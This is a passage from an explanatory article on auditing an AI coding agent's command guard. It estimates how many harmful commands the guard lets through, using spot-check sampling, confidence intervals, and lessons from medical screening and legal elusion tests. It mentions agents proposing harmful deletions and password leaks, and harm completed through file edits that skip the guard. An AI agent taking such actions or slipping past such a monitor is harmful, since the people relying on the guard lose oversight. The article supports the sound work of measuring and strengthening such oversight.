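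A workable rule is to count the harm once, at the command that completes it, which here is the upload. Similarly, if an agent writes a harmful program to a file, Anthropic's classifier judges the file's contents when the agent tries to run it. The rule misses harm when the last step is a file edit that skips the guard, because that edit won't appear in a sample of allowed commands. A reviewer who reads only one session can also miss harm spread over several.

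### When the guard or the traffic changes

A miss rate estimated from a sample applies to the guard and traffic sampled, and may not hold after either changes. When the company in the previous section relaxed a rule, the number of harmful commands its guard stopped fell from 400 to 350, and the number it missed rose from 100 to 150. If the company combined the new count of stops with its old estimate of 99 misses, it would report a miss rate of 99/449, or 22%, when the true rate had risen to 30%.

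Guards change often. Anthropic updated its classifier in 2026 after the AI safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update can therefore change which commands get through as well as how many. Customers can also add their own rules and lists of trusted systems, so two companies using the same version of the classifier may have different miss rates.

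The miss rate can change even if nobody touches the guard. Suppose that the company's guard misses 10% of harmful deletions and 60% of password leaks:

| | Harmful deletions | Password leaks | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First month | 400 | 100 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 20% |
| Second month | 200 | 300 | 20 + 180 = 200 | 40% |

The guard's catch rate for each kind of harm is the same in both months, but its overall miss rate doubles because the agents propose more of the kind it handles badly. A new agent model, a new group of users, a different type of project or a change in default settings could cause such a shift. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so the classifier began receiving commands from users who had previously approved them by hand.

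The log should record the agent model and the guard's version and settings with every command. If the guard changes mid-month, the company should estimate the two periods separately, using each period's own sample, number of allowed commands and number of harmful stops. A single estimate for the whole month would average the two versions and could hide that the newer one was worse.

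## How wide the uncertainty is when the sample is small

The company reviewed 1,000 allowed commands, found one miss, and estimated a miss rate of 19.8%. Another sample from the same log could easily have given a different estimate. With 100 misses among 99,000 allowed commands, about 36% of samples this size would contain no misses, 37% one, 19% two, and 8% three or more. The estimated miss rate could therefore range from 0% with no misses to 43% or more with at least three.

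A 95% confidence interval expresses this sampling error as a range. The method used to calculate it produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Webber stresses that the 95% describes the method, since any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't. There are several such methods, and their intervals differ most when the count is near zero, which is normal for a spot check.

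### Three intervals for one miss in 1,000

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains the omission rates that could plausibly have produced the sample. If *X* is the number of misses in a random sample of *n* commands and the reviewers found *k*, the limits are the rates at which:

- upper limit: the probability that *X* ≤ *k* is 2.5%
- lower limit: the probability that *X* ≥ *k* is 2.5%

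For one miss in 1,000, the limits are 0.0025% and 0.556%. Multiplying by the 99,000 allowed commands gives about 2.5 to 550 misses. The company reviewed every stopped command and found 400 harmful ones, so the miss rate is between 2.5/402.5, or 0.6%, and 550/950, or 58%. Based on this sample, the guard could be missing almost no harmful commands or more than half of them.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, uses a normal curve as an approximation. With *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

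(*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± (*z*√*n* / (*n* + *z*²)) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)

The formula looks clumsy because the method calculates the sampling error separately for each candidate rate. This correctly makes the interval lopsided near zero.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution, which describes which rates are plausible before anyone looks at the data. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a miss and half a harmless command to the sample. After *k* misses in *n* reviews, the result is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + ½ and *n* − *k* + ½, and the interval is its middle 95%. When *k* is zero, the lower limit is set to zero.

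| Method | Misses in the month | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 2.5 to 550 | 0.6% to 58% |
| Wilson | 17 to 559 | 4% to 58% |
| Jeffreys | 11 to 462 | 3% to 54% |

The exact interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but often much more than 95%, so it is wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't need the guarantee, and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. Those two methods average close to 95% coverage across all possible rates, but can fall short at particular ones. If the guard had missed only 17 commands in the month, about one sample in six would contain at least one of them, and the Wilson interval from such a sample would start above 17. Brown and colleagues found that Wilson's coverage drops to about 84% at this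 rate. The upper limit matters most for a safety claim, and the exact and Wilson upper limits are nearly the same.

The width of the interval for the miss rate also depends on how many harmful commands the guard caught. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article for specialists in legal document search, gives an example in which lawyers check 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find 5 that are relevant. The discarded pile therefore contains roughly 400 to 3,000 relevant documents. The search missed between 1% and 9% of all relevant documents if it had already found 30,000, but between 9% and 43% if it had found only 4,000. If only 25 of the company's stops had been harmful, one miss in 1,000 checked commands would put the guard's miss rate anywhere from 9% to 96%.

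### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Introductory statistics courses teach a simpler formula, the Wald or normal interval:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For one miss in 1,000, the formula gives −95 to 293 misses. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is a little over half of the exact one. With no misses in the sample, *p* is zero and the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, wrongly implying that the guard missed nothing. In the invented month, 36% of samples would contain no misses, and the supposed 95% interval would contain the true number of misses only about 64% of the time.

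Larger samples don't reliably solve the problem. Brown and colleagues calculated how often the normal interval contains a true rate of 0.5%, about five times the omission rate in the example. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one positive item, which make up about 15% of all samples. At 592 items, the upper limit for these samples falls just below 0.5%, so the interval misses the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 items and then falls to 85.2% at 954.

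The bootstrap, another popular method, has a similar weakness. It draws thousands of new samples from the reviewed commands and records how much the estimate varies. If the reviewed commands include no misses, the new samples won't either, so the estimate won't vary at all. If they include one, the usual bootstrap interval has an upper limit of three misses per 1,000, or 297 in the month.

The same problem arises in evaluations of language models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated evaluations of 15 to 100 yes-or-no items. A close variant of the normal interval contained the true value 83.7% of the time on average, and 16.6% in the worst case. The Wilson interval averaged 95.3% and never fell below 90.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty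 in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested intervals for classifiers' recall and found the normal interval and the basic bootstrap least accurate.

### When the sample contains no misses

If the true omission rate is *p*, a sample of *n* commands contains no misses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. The paper advises using the rule for samples of more than 30.

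For 1,000 reviews without a miss, the limit is about 0.3%. The month could still contain 296 misses, a miss rate of 296/696, or 43%. This limit is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The two-sided exact interval allows only 2.5% there, which raises the upper limit to 365 misses and a miss rate of 48%. After only 100 reviews without a miss, the one-sided limit on the miss rate is 88%.

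The rule also gives the number of clean reviews needed to rule out a given rate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives 59 clean transcripts for a flaw that affects 5% of transcripts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 clean tests for a harm rate of 1%. Harmful commands are much rarer in the invented month, so the company would need about 3,000 clean reviews to rule out a miss rate above 20%.

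A guard could easily fail that test even if it were much better than required. If it missed 44 commands and caught 400, its miss rate would be 10%, half the permitted maximum, but only about a quarter of samples of 3,000 would contain no misses. A guard with a miss rate of 5% would pass about half the time. Dimm found the same problem in legal searches in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*. A test that accepts a search only if the sample contains no missed documents, and that is strict enough to reject searches with recall below 70%, will usually reject any search with recall below 94%. A team whose guard fails such a test can't keep drawing new samples until one contains no misses, because a bad guard would eventually pass too.

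Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing how likely it is under two harm rates. A run of 520 tests with no harm is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart. In the invented month, a clean sample of 1,000 would be about 2.7 times as likely with 100 misses as with 200, which is some evidence for the lower number but too little to rule out the higher one.

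### How many reviews a useful estimate takes

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of misses the reviewers find. When misses are rare, the number in a sample varies from one sample to the next with a standard deviation of about √*k*. Relative to *k*, the typical error is:

√*k* / *k* = 1/√*k*

The standard error is 100% of the estimate when the sample contains one miss (a harmful command the guard let through), 32% when it contains ten, and 10% when it contains a hundred. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, except at small counts, where it is lopsided. Reviewing more commands reduces this relative uncertainty only by finding more misses.

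The next table gives exact intervals, assuming the sample contains the number of misses expected in the invented month, about one per 990 reviews.

| Allowed commands reviewed | Misses found | Typical error in the number of misses | 95% interval for misses | 95% interval for miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 2.5 to 550 | 0.6% to 58% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 71% | 12 to 357 | 3% to 47% |
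| 5,000 | 5 | 45% | 32 to 231 | 7% to 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 47 to 182 | 11% to 31% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 22% | 60 to 153 | 13% to 28% |

For other traffic, the number of reviews needed is the desired number of misses divided by the omission rate. If one allowed command in 10,000 were harmful, finding ten misses would take about 100,000 reviews. A better guard's miss rate is therefore harder to measure in relative terms, but easier to show to be low. If the company reviewed 10,000 allowed commands and found one miss, the upper limit would be 55 misses, or a miss rate of 12%.

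Mohl and colleagues met this limit when testing AI scanners that look for flaws in transcripts of agent benchmarks. They calculated that they would need about 100 confirmed flaws to measure a scanner's sensitivity to within 8.5 percentage points. For one kind of flaw, people checked 167 transcripts but confirmed only 10 flaws, and the 95% interval for one scanner's sensitivity ran from 42% to 100%. For another kind, they confirmed 62 flaws, and the same scanner's interval ran from 58% to 84%.

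Dimm notes that lawyers traditionally estimate a legal search's recall to within 5 percentage points by reviewing random documents until they have about 400 relevant ones. In the invented month, where 0.5% of commands are harmful, that would mean reviewing 80,000 of the 100,000 commands. The rule assumes the worst case, a recall of 50%, and a collection much larger than the sample. The company needs fewer reviews because it has already reviewed all the stopped commands and the log is finite, but it would still have to review about 28,000 allowed commands to estimate a 20% miss rate to within 5 points.

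### Noticing that misses have doubled

Suppose the guard catches 400 harmful commands each month, but misses rise from 100 one month to 200 the next. The miss rate would go from 20% to 33%. How many commands would the company have to review each month to notice the increase?

Let λ be the expected number of misses in the first month's sample. If the miss rate doubles, the expected number in a second-month sample of the same size is 2λ, a difference of λ. The variance of each count is about equal to its average, so the difference has a variance of about λ + 2λ = 3λ and a standard error of about √(3λ).

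To treat a difference as real at the usual 5% level, the company needs one of at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference also varies by chance, and to clear that threshold 80% of the time, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

λ / √(3λ) = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80

λ = 3 × 2.80² ≈ 23.5

At one miss per 990 allowed commands, finding 23.5 misses takes roughly 23,000 reviews a month, nearly a quarter of everything the guard allowed. With 1,000 reviews a month, the second sample would contain no more misses than the first about 40% of the time. A sample of that size can reliably detect only a roughly tenfold rise, from 100 misses to 1,000, which would raise the miss rate from 20% to 71%.

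The company could spread the work out by reviewing about 3,900 commands a month and comparing one half-year with the next. It would detect the doubling just as reliably, but only after the guard had been missing twice as many harmful commands for six months. The comparison would also be hard to interpret if the guard had changed several times during either period.

### When the number of harmful stops is also an estimate

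Converting the limits one at a time works when the company knows how many stops were harmful. In the previous section's blind review, reviewers judged only 500 of the 1,000 stops, so the number of harmful stops was also an estimate. The interval for the miss rate then has to allow for the error in both estimates.

Webber compared nine ways of calculating such an interval for document searches. In the example where the true recall was 25% but the average estimate was 31%, the search had retrieved 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 among the 100,000 it did not retrieve. A sample of 100 unretrieved documents contains three relevant ones on average. If the lawyers find three and know how many relevant documents the search retrieved, they estimate a recall of 25%. Finding four lowers the estimate only to 20%, but finding two raises it to 33%, one to 50%, and none to 100%. The overestimates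 are larger than the underestimates, so the average is too high and a symmetrical interval fits badly.

Webber tested the nine methods in three simulations: a broad mix of searches, searches modelled on large lawsuits, and searches of small collections in which reviewers could check a large share of the documents. Each simulation included 1,000 searches, with 1,000 samples from each. The table gives the average share of supposed 95% intervals that contained the true recall.

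| Method | Broad mix | Large lawsuits | Small collections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple proportion of the relevant documents | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Normal | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Normal, adding 1 to each count | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Normal, adding 2 to each count | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Koopman's interval for a ratio | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Beta with Jeffreys prior | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Beta-binomial with half prior | 95% | 95% | 95% |

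Two other versions of the beta-binomial method, with different priors, also averaged 95% in all three settings. The lawsuit simulations most closely resemble a guard. In them, 0.3% to 11.5% of the documents were relevant, and the samples of unretrieved documents often contained few or no relevant ones. The normal interval averaged only 86% there and did far worse for some individual searches.

Webber recommends the beta-binomial method with the half prior, which was slightly better balanced than the other versions. For a guard it works like this:

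1. Draw a plausible omission rate from a beta distribution with parameters *k* + ½ and *n* − *k* + ½, as in the Jeffreys interval.
2. Use that rate to draw a plausible number of misses among the allowed commands nobody reviewed, and add the *k* that reviewers found.
3. Do the same for the harmful stops, or use the exact number if reviewers judged them all.
4. Calculate the miss rate, repeat the process 40,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results.

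With one miss in a sample of 1,000 and 400 stopped commands known to be harmful, this method gives a range of about 11 to 460 misses, or a miss rate of 3% to 53%. If the sample contains no misses, the lower limit is zero.

The choice of method also changed published results when Webber recalculated the intervals from the TREC Legal Track, a research exercise in which teams searched the same collection. For one team with an estimated recall of 86.5%, the normal interval was 83% to 90%, while the beta-binomial interval was 62% to 88%. For another team, the normal method gave an upper limit of 107%, even though the team had missed several documents known to be relevant.

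Webber tested how to divide 5,000 reviews between retrieved and unretrieved documents. Giving 20% to the retrieved documents and 80% to the rest kept the interval for recall close to its narrowest in a range of searches, but too few retrieved documents were reviewed for a good estimate of precision. The same split suits a guard. With 2,000 reviews, the company could check 400 stops and 1,600 allowed commands instead of 1,000 of each. The typical error in the number of harmful stops would rise from zero to about 5%, while that in the number of misses would fall from about 100% to 79%. A team that needs to read every stop for other reasons, such as fixing false alarms, should add reviews of allowed commands instead of moving them. A later section covers how to sample some groups of allowed commands more heavily than others.

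### When reviewers sample whole sessions

The intervals above assume that the company draws commands individually. If it instead reviews 1,000 commands from 20 sessions, 50 from each, the estimate is usually less precise. This is because commands from one session share a user, a task and an agent, so misses tend to come in groups.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, where *m* is the number of commands per session and ρ is the correlation between commands in the same session:

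design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 1,000 reviews would be worth about 290 individually drawn ones, and the interval would be nearly twice as wide. The correlation can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones.

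*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that perfectly correlated items count as a single observation. If the commands within each session were perfectly correlated, 20 sessions would be worth 20 reviews, no matter how many commands the reviewers read. Twenty sessions are also too few for the standard correction for this correlation to work well. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which the corrected errors tend to be too small. Anglin found that accurate intervals need an adjustment for the number of groups as well as for the smaller effective sample.

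A company that draws commands individually from the whole log doesn't need this correction to estimate that month's misses. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that correlation within groups isn't enough to require the correction, because the need for it depends on how researchers drew the sample. Even if an agent stuck in a loop produced 60 of the 100 misses, each of the 99,000 allowed commands would still have the same chance of selection, and the exact interval would still be valid.

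### Describing one month and predicting the next

If the company reviewed all 99,000 allowed commands without error, it would know that month's miss rate exactly. Webber's recommended method likewise treats the documents as a fixed collection, so the width of the interval shrinks to zero as reviewers approach the end. Anglin instead treats the reviewed texts as a sample from an unlimited supply, because the aim is to learn how well a classifier will do on new texts. Under that approach, some uncertainty remains even after a complete review, because the next month's commands will be different.

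With a small sample, the uncertainty is similar whether the company is estimating one month's misses or predicting the next month's. If it reviewed 10,000 allowed commands and found 10 misses, the standard error would be about 30 misses for that month and about 33 for a prediction of the next, assuming that the underlying rate stayed the same and misses occurred independently. The difference grows as the sample becomes a larger part of the log. Detecting a doubling of the underlying rate takes 23,000 reviews a month, but about 19,000 would be enough to show only that the second month's log contained more misses than the first month's.

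Clustering matters for prediction even if the company draws its commands individually. In the example of the looping agent, a similar month without a loop would have 40 misses, and one with two loops would have 160. An interval that assumes misses are independent would be too narrow to cover this variation. The company can't tell from one month's log how often loops occur, but comparing estimates from several months would give it a better idea.

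A prediction for the next month also depends on that month's traffic being similar to the traffic sampled. Kaur lists this as a separate requirement for any safety evaluation, and no confidence interval includes the risk that the traffic or the guard will change.

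## What medical screening and legal document searches show about the method

Medical researchers and lawyers have long checked what a test or search flagged more thoroughly than what it didn't flag. Their results show how well a sample of unflagged patients or documents measures misses in practice, when some people refuse examinations and some plans fail because they require too much work.

### How one patient can change the result

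In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) imagine 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among everyone who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to the full size of each group gives about 67 cancers caught and 50 missed, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

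The correction is right to lower the figure, but it depends heavily on those five patients. Each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten people, so one more or one fewer cancer among the 40 changes the result a great deal:

| Cancers found in 40 patients with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

The jumps get bigger as the count falls. They are bigger still in the invented month, where each sampled command represents 99.

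Cronin and Vickers then simulated 5,000 people, about 10% of whom had a disease, and a test that gives each person a score. They measured the test's accuracy as the probability that a sick person scores higher than a healthy one, which is 50% for a useless test and 100% for a perfect one. The test's true accuracy was 75%. They gave the definitive examination to 10% of the people and chose high scorers more often, as happens in screening, so that about a third of the top tenth were examined but fewer than one in 100 of the bottom tenth.

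Five runs on the same 5,000 people gave corrected accuracies from 55% to 85%, so the test could look nearly worthless or very good depending on who was examined. Over 2,000 repetitions, the average was close to the truth, but the 95% bootstrap confidence intervals, which do badly when misses are rare, contained the true value only 77% of the time. Examining 30% of the people raised the coverage to 89%, and examining 60% raised it to 93%.

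A further simulation shows that coverage depends on who gets checked as well as how many. When the researchers examined 60% of the people (3,000) but almost none of the lowest-scoring 30%, coverage fell to 67%. When they examined only 10% (about 500) but spread the examinations much more evenly, it was 93%. A company that reviews every stopped command but hardly any allowed ones has the same problem as the researchers had with 3,000 examinations.

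Published studies had the same problem. One reported that a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, had a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and none of those 122 who had tested negative had the disease. Cronin and Vickers calculated that finding the disease in just one of them would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

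Another study estimated the accuracy of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer at 86% in men under 60, using the same measure as the simulation. It found no cancers among the roughly 2,300 men with very low PSA levels. Finding one would have lowered the estimate to 78%. A separate trial biopsied men regardless of their PSA level, and its data suggest that those 2,300 men had well over 100 cancers.

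A study of heart scans gave a more stable estimate because it counted 32 misses. With 25 or 40 misses instead, its corrected sensitivity would change only from 65% to 68% or 62%. But only 97 of the 6,745 patients with a normal scan had the definitive examination, and about a third of those 97 had heart disease. If doctors chose patients for the examination because they were worried about them, the corrected sensitivity is too low, and a larger count of misses would not correct that.

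When misses are common, a sample can show how many cases a screen misses. *The Value of a Checklist for Child Abuse in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* tested a checklist by tracking which children were reported to child protection services within ten months. In the study's sample, the checklist had flagged 9 of the 61 reported children, or 14.8%. The other 52 came from a sample of the children it hadn't flagged. Scaled up to all the children who visited, those 52 represented 478 missed children, so the checklist had caught 9 of 487, or 1.8%.

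With 52 misses in the sample, the sampling error is modest. The total was probably between about 360 and 630, which puts the detection rate between 1.4% and 2.5%. The study's confidence interval for the unscaled rate was 7% to 26%, which excludes the scaled rate. Neither rate accounts for abuse that nobody reported.

### When the checking doesn't go to plan

A cervical screening study in Zimbabwe shows how a sound design can go wrong in practice. It tested visual inspection, in which a health worker applies dilute acetic acid to the cervix and looks for abnormal areas. In the first phase, 10% of the women with a negative result had the definitive examination. Among the women examined, the test's sensitivity was 66%. Correcting for the unexamined women lowered it to 20% (confidence interval 17% to 23%), which made the test look useless.

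In the second phase, nearly all the women had the examination, and the sensitivity was 77%. The first phase had needed more examinations than the country's clinics could provide, and the women with negative results were no longer being chosen for examination at random. If those who were examined were more often ill than the rest, the correction counted each of their illnesses about ten times, attributing illness to women who were healthy. Adjusting for the women's smear results and history of sexually transmitted disease didn't explain the discrepancy. The narrow interval accounted for chance in the random selection but not for staff departing from that selection.

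The same thing could happen to a command guard's spot check without anyone intending it. Suppose the company marks 1,000 allowed commands for review, but the reviewers fall behind and finish only 500. If they started with the ones that looked suspicious, they would probably still find the one harmful command. The company would then estimate 198 misses instead of 99, and a miss rate of 33% instead of 20%. If they had reviewed the commands in random order, the 500 would still be a random sample, though a smaller one.

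Researchers can also go wrong in the opposite direction by treating unchecked people as healthy. Kelly, Jaafar and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of cervical cancer screening strategies for high-grade cervical intraepithelial neoplasia*, combined studies of women with HIV. Some studies took a biopsy from nearly every woman. Others took biopsies mainly from women with an abnormal result and counted the rest as free of disease. For visual inspection, the results differed sharply:

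| Women who had a biopsy | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Women found to have the disease |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 95% | 56% (45% to 66%) | 21% |
| 50% to 95% | 65% (52% to 76%) | 13% |
| Under 50% | 84% (79% to 88%) | 8% |

In the less thorough studies, fewer women appear to have the disease and the test appears to catch more of those who do, as one would expect if those studies overlooked cases the test had missed. But the rows combine different studies of different women, and incomplete checking can't explain the whole pattern. With a true sensitivity of 56% and disease in 21% of women, the test would catch disease in about 11.5% of all women. If incomplete checking alone made its sensitivity look like 84%, the studies would still have found disease in about 14% of women, well above the 8% in the last row. The women in those studies were therefore probably healthier as well.

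A Swiss study, *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional* (Bigras and de Marval, 2005), avoided both mistakes, but its results raise a different difficulty. The researchers gave 13,842 women both a smear test and an HPV test, and both were negative for 12,508 of them. They invited up to 700 of these women, chosen at random, for a biopsy, with a target of 500. Of the 502 women who had one, none had a high-grade lesion, the kind most likely to become cancer.

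From this they estimated that a woman with two negative tests had a 100% chance of being free of such lesions, with an interval of 99.98% to 100%. That interval would be about right if they had done biopsies on all 13,842 women. With biopsies on 502 of the 12,508 women with two negative tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6%, or 75 missed lesions. The published interval allows two or three. The women with at least one positive test had about 105 lesions, after scaling up for those who had no usable biopsy, so the two tests together could have caught as few as 58% of all lesions.

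The researchers also cited two studies, in Costa Rica and China, that found no high-grade lesions in women with two negative tests. The three studies included 1,926 biopsies in total. If the women were similar enough to combine, the limit for the Swiss group falls to about 20 missed lesions, and the two tests caught at least 84%. A company could combine several months of spot checks in the same way if the guard and the traffic had stayed much the same.

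### How lawyers test what a search left behind

In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case. There may be millions of emails to search, so lawyers use search terms or software to find the relevant ones. They call the documents the search doesn't select the null set. In an elusion test, they review a random sample of the null set, and the elusion rate is the share of those documents that turn out to be relevant. For a command guard, the null set corresponds to the allowed commands, the elusion test to a spot check, and the elusion rate to the omission rate.

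In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a 2018 decision, the plaintiffs wanted to test a random sample of the null set, the documents the search hadn't returned. The defendants proposed discussing further searches only if the other side reasonably believed that some category of document was missing. The check would then have depended on complaints from people who hadn't seen the documents. Similarly, a company that waits for complaints about an AI agent relies on users who may not know what the agent did.

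*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent dispute, shows an elusion test in detail. Deal Genius had searched its email using terms that O2COOL supplied. The null set contained 590,706 documents. Deal Genius reviewed a random sample of 2,397 of them and found 2 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Applied to the whole null set, that rate implies about 490 missed relevant documents, with an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 1,800.

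O2COOL then proposed another search term, which combined a description of the product with two people's names. The term found 28 documents in the null set, all relevant and none in the sample. Philip Favro, the special master appointed by the court to settle such disputes, thought this cast doubt on the elusion test. He also ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a second new term, which had found 18 more documents, or 50 counting attachments and related emails.

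The order was sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence against the test. A random sample of 2,397 from 590,706 would include none of any particular 28 documents about 89% of the time. Finding 28 is also consistent with the estimate that between 60 and 1,800 remain, because the sample estimated how much the search had missed and the new search terms recovered some of it. A guard team likewise needs targeted searches of its log to find particular kinds of harm, but shouldn't expect a small random sample to have already included them.

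Favro also noted that the null set included perhaps hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the relevant period, because Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes. These extra emails lower the elusion rate. They don't bias the estimated number of missed documents, because the rate is multiplied by a larger null set, but they make the estimate less precise. If there were 490 missed documents and Deal Genius had first removed 300,000 irrelevant emails, a sample of the same size would have contained about four relevant documents on average instead of two.

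The usual standards for these tests can make a weak result look strong. The order says lawyers typically choose a sample size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points, which is nearly 12,000 documents in this null set. It also says the parties may agree to stop searching if the elusion rate is below a benchmark such as 2%, though it warns against relying on this when relevant documents are rare. A 2% benchmark would be meaningless for a guard. Only 0.5% of all commands in the invented month were harmful, so the company would pass even with the guard switched off.

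The elusion rate, like a guard's omission rate, is a poor guide to completeness unless one also knows how much the search found. eDiscovery Science (2016) argues that recall, the share of relevant documents found, is the measure of completeness, and treats elusion as one way to estimate recall.

### The dispute over using an elusion sample alone

Lawyers disagree about whether a sample of the null set is enough to estimate recall. e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* argues that it is, under certain conditions. The method divides the number of relevant documents found by the number found plus the number missed. The upper limit for the number missed gives the low estimate of recall, and the lower limit gives the high one. The company did the same calculation in the previous section when it turned an interval for misses into one for the miss rate.

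The method is justified on the grounds that missed documents can only be among those the party didn't hand over, so reviewing anything else wastes effort. The party must have carefully verified the documents it did hand over, so that their number is known. Dimm showed that eRecall, an earlier method that subtracts the estimated misses from an estimated total of relevant documents, needs as many reviews as estimating recall directly. e-Discovery Team avoids the estimated total by requiring a verified count.

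ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* makes the opposing case. Its author works for a legal technology firm and advises plaintiffs, who tend to benefit from stricter tests. The article describes a common type of search in which software ranks the documents, people review those near the top, and everything else stays unread. In its invented example, people have marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and 4 million are unread. A sample from each group gives these results:

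| | Documents | Sampled | Found relevant | Estimated relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread documents would give a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Almost all of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that people had read and wrongly marked as irrelevant. Correcting only the first row would reduce the estimate from 76% to 74%. A confidence interval based on the sample of unread documents wouldn't reveal the problem, because it runs from about 70% to 81%, far above 37%.

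The article cites real cases of such gaps. In five comparisons from a 2024 study by O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues, recall estimates from an elusion sample were 16 to 36 percentage points higher than those from a sample of every group. The largest gap was between 91% and 55%. A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found no relevant documents in its sample of the unread ones, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert who reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions estimated recall at 64%. By then, judges in two large cases, one over Uber and one over insulin prices, had refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

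Much of the disagreement is about whether the null set should include documents that people rejected. e-Discovery Team says that a party may leave them out to focus on more likely errors, but may want to include them if it doubts the reviewers' accuracy. The examples from ACEDS suggest that a party should include them unless it has checked the reviewers' accuracy. Relevant documents were far more common among the rejected documents than among the unread ones, as expected when the software had ranked the rejected documents near the top.

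Claude Code's guard has a similar group, the commands that its fast filter flagged but its slower check released. Suppose the company's guard works the same way, and that 9,000 of the 99,000 allowed commands, including 60 of the 100 misses, were flagged and then released. Anthropic's published error rates imply roughly that share of misses. If the company sampled only the 90,000 commands that the filter cleared at once, it would on average estimate 40 misses and a miss rate of about 9%, less than half the true rate. The sample therefore has to include commands that the guard let through at either stage.

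Repeated testing can also make results look better than they should. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common practice in which lawyers stop searching once a sample of the unread documents passes a test. If the sample fails, they use it to train the software further, search again and draw a new sample. Each round is another chance to pass by luck. A guard team might do the same by fixing the rule behind each miss it finds and then sampling again. If the fixes made no difference and 100 misses remained each time, a single sample of 1,000 would contain no misses about 36% of the time, but at least one of five such samples would contain none about 89% of the time.

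Some lawyers doubt that every search needs such a test. According to Roitblat's *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*, Grossman and Cormack argued that lawyers can, under certain conditions, rely on scientific studies of a search method, because measuring each search is burdensome and can mislead. Roitblat replied that they had overestimated the burden, and that a method that works in the laboratory may not work in a particular case. The 2024 study partly supports his second point. Its more thorough estimates of recall ranged from 24% to 69% across the five comparisons, so a single published figure would have been a poor guide. A company faces the same choice between trusting a guard's published miss rate and measuring the rate itself.

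### A search filter with one miss in 1,000

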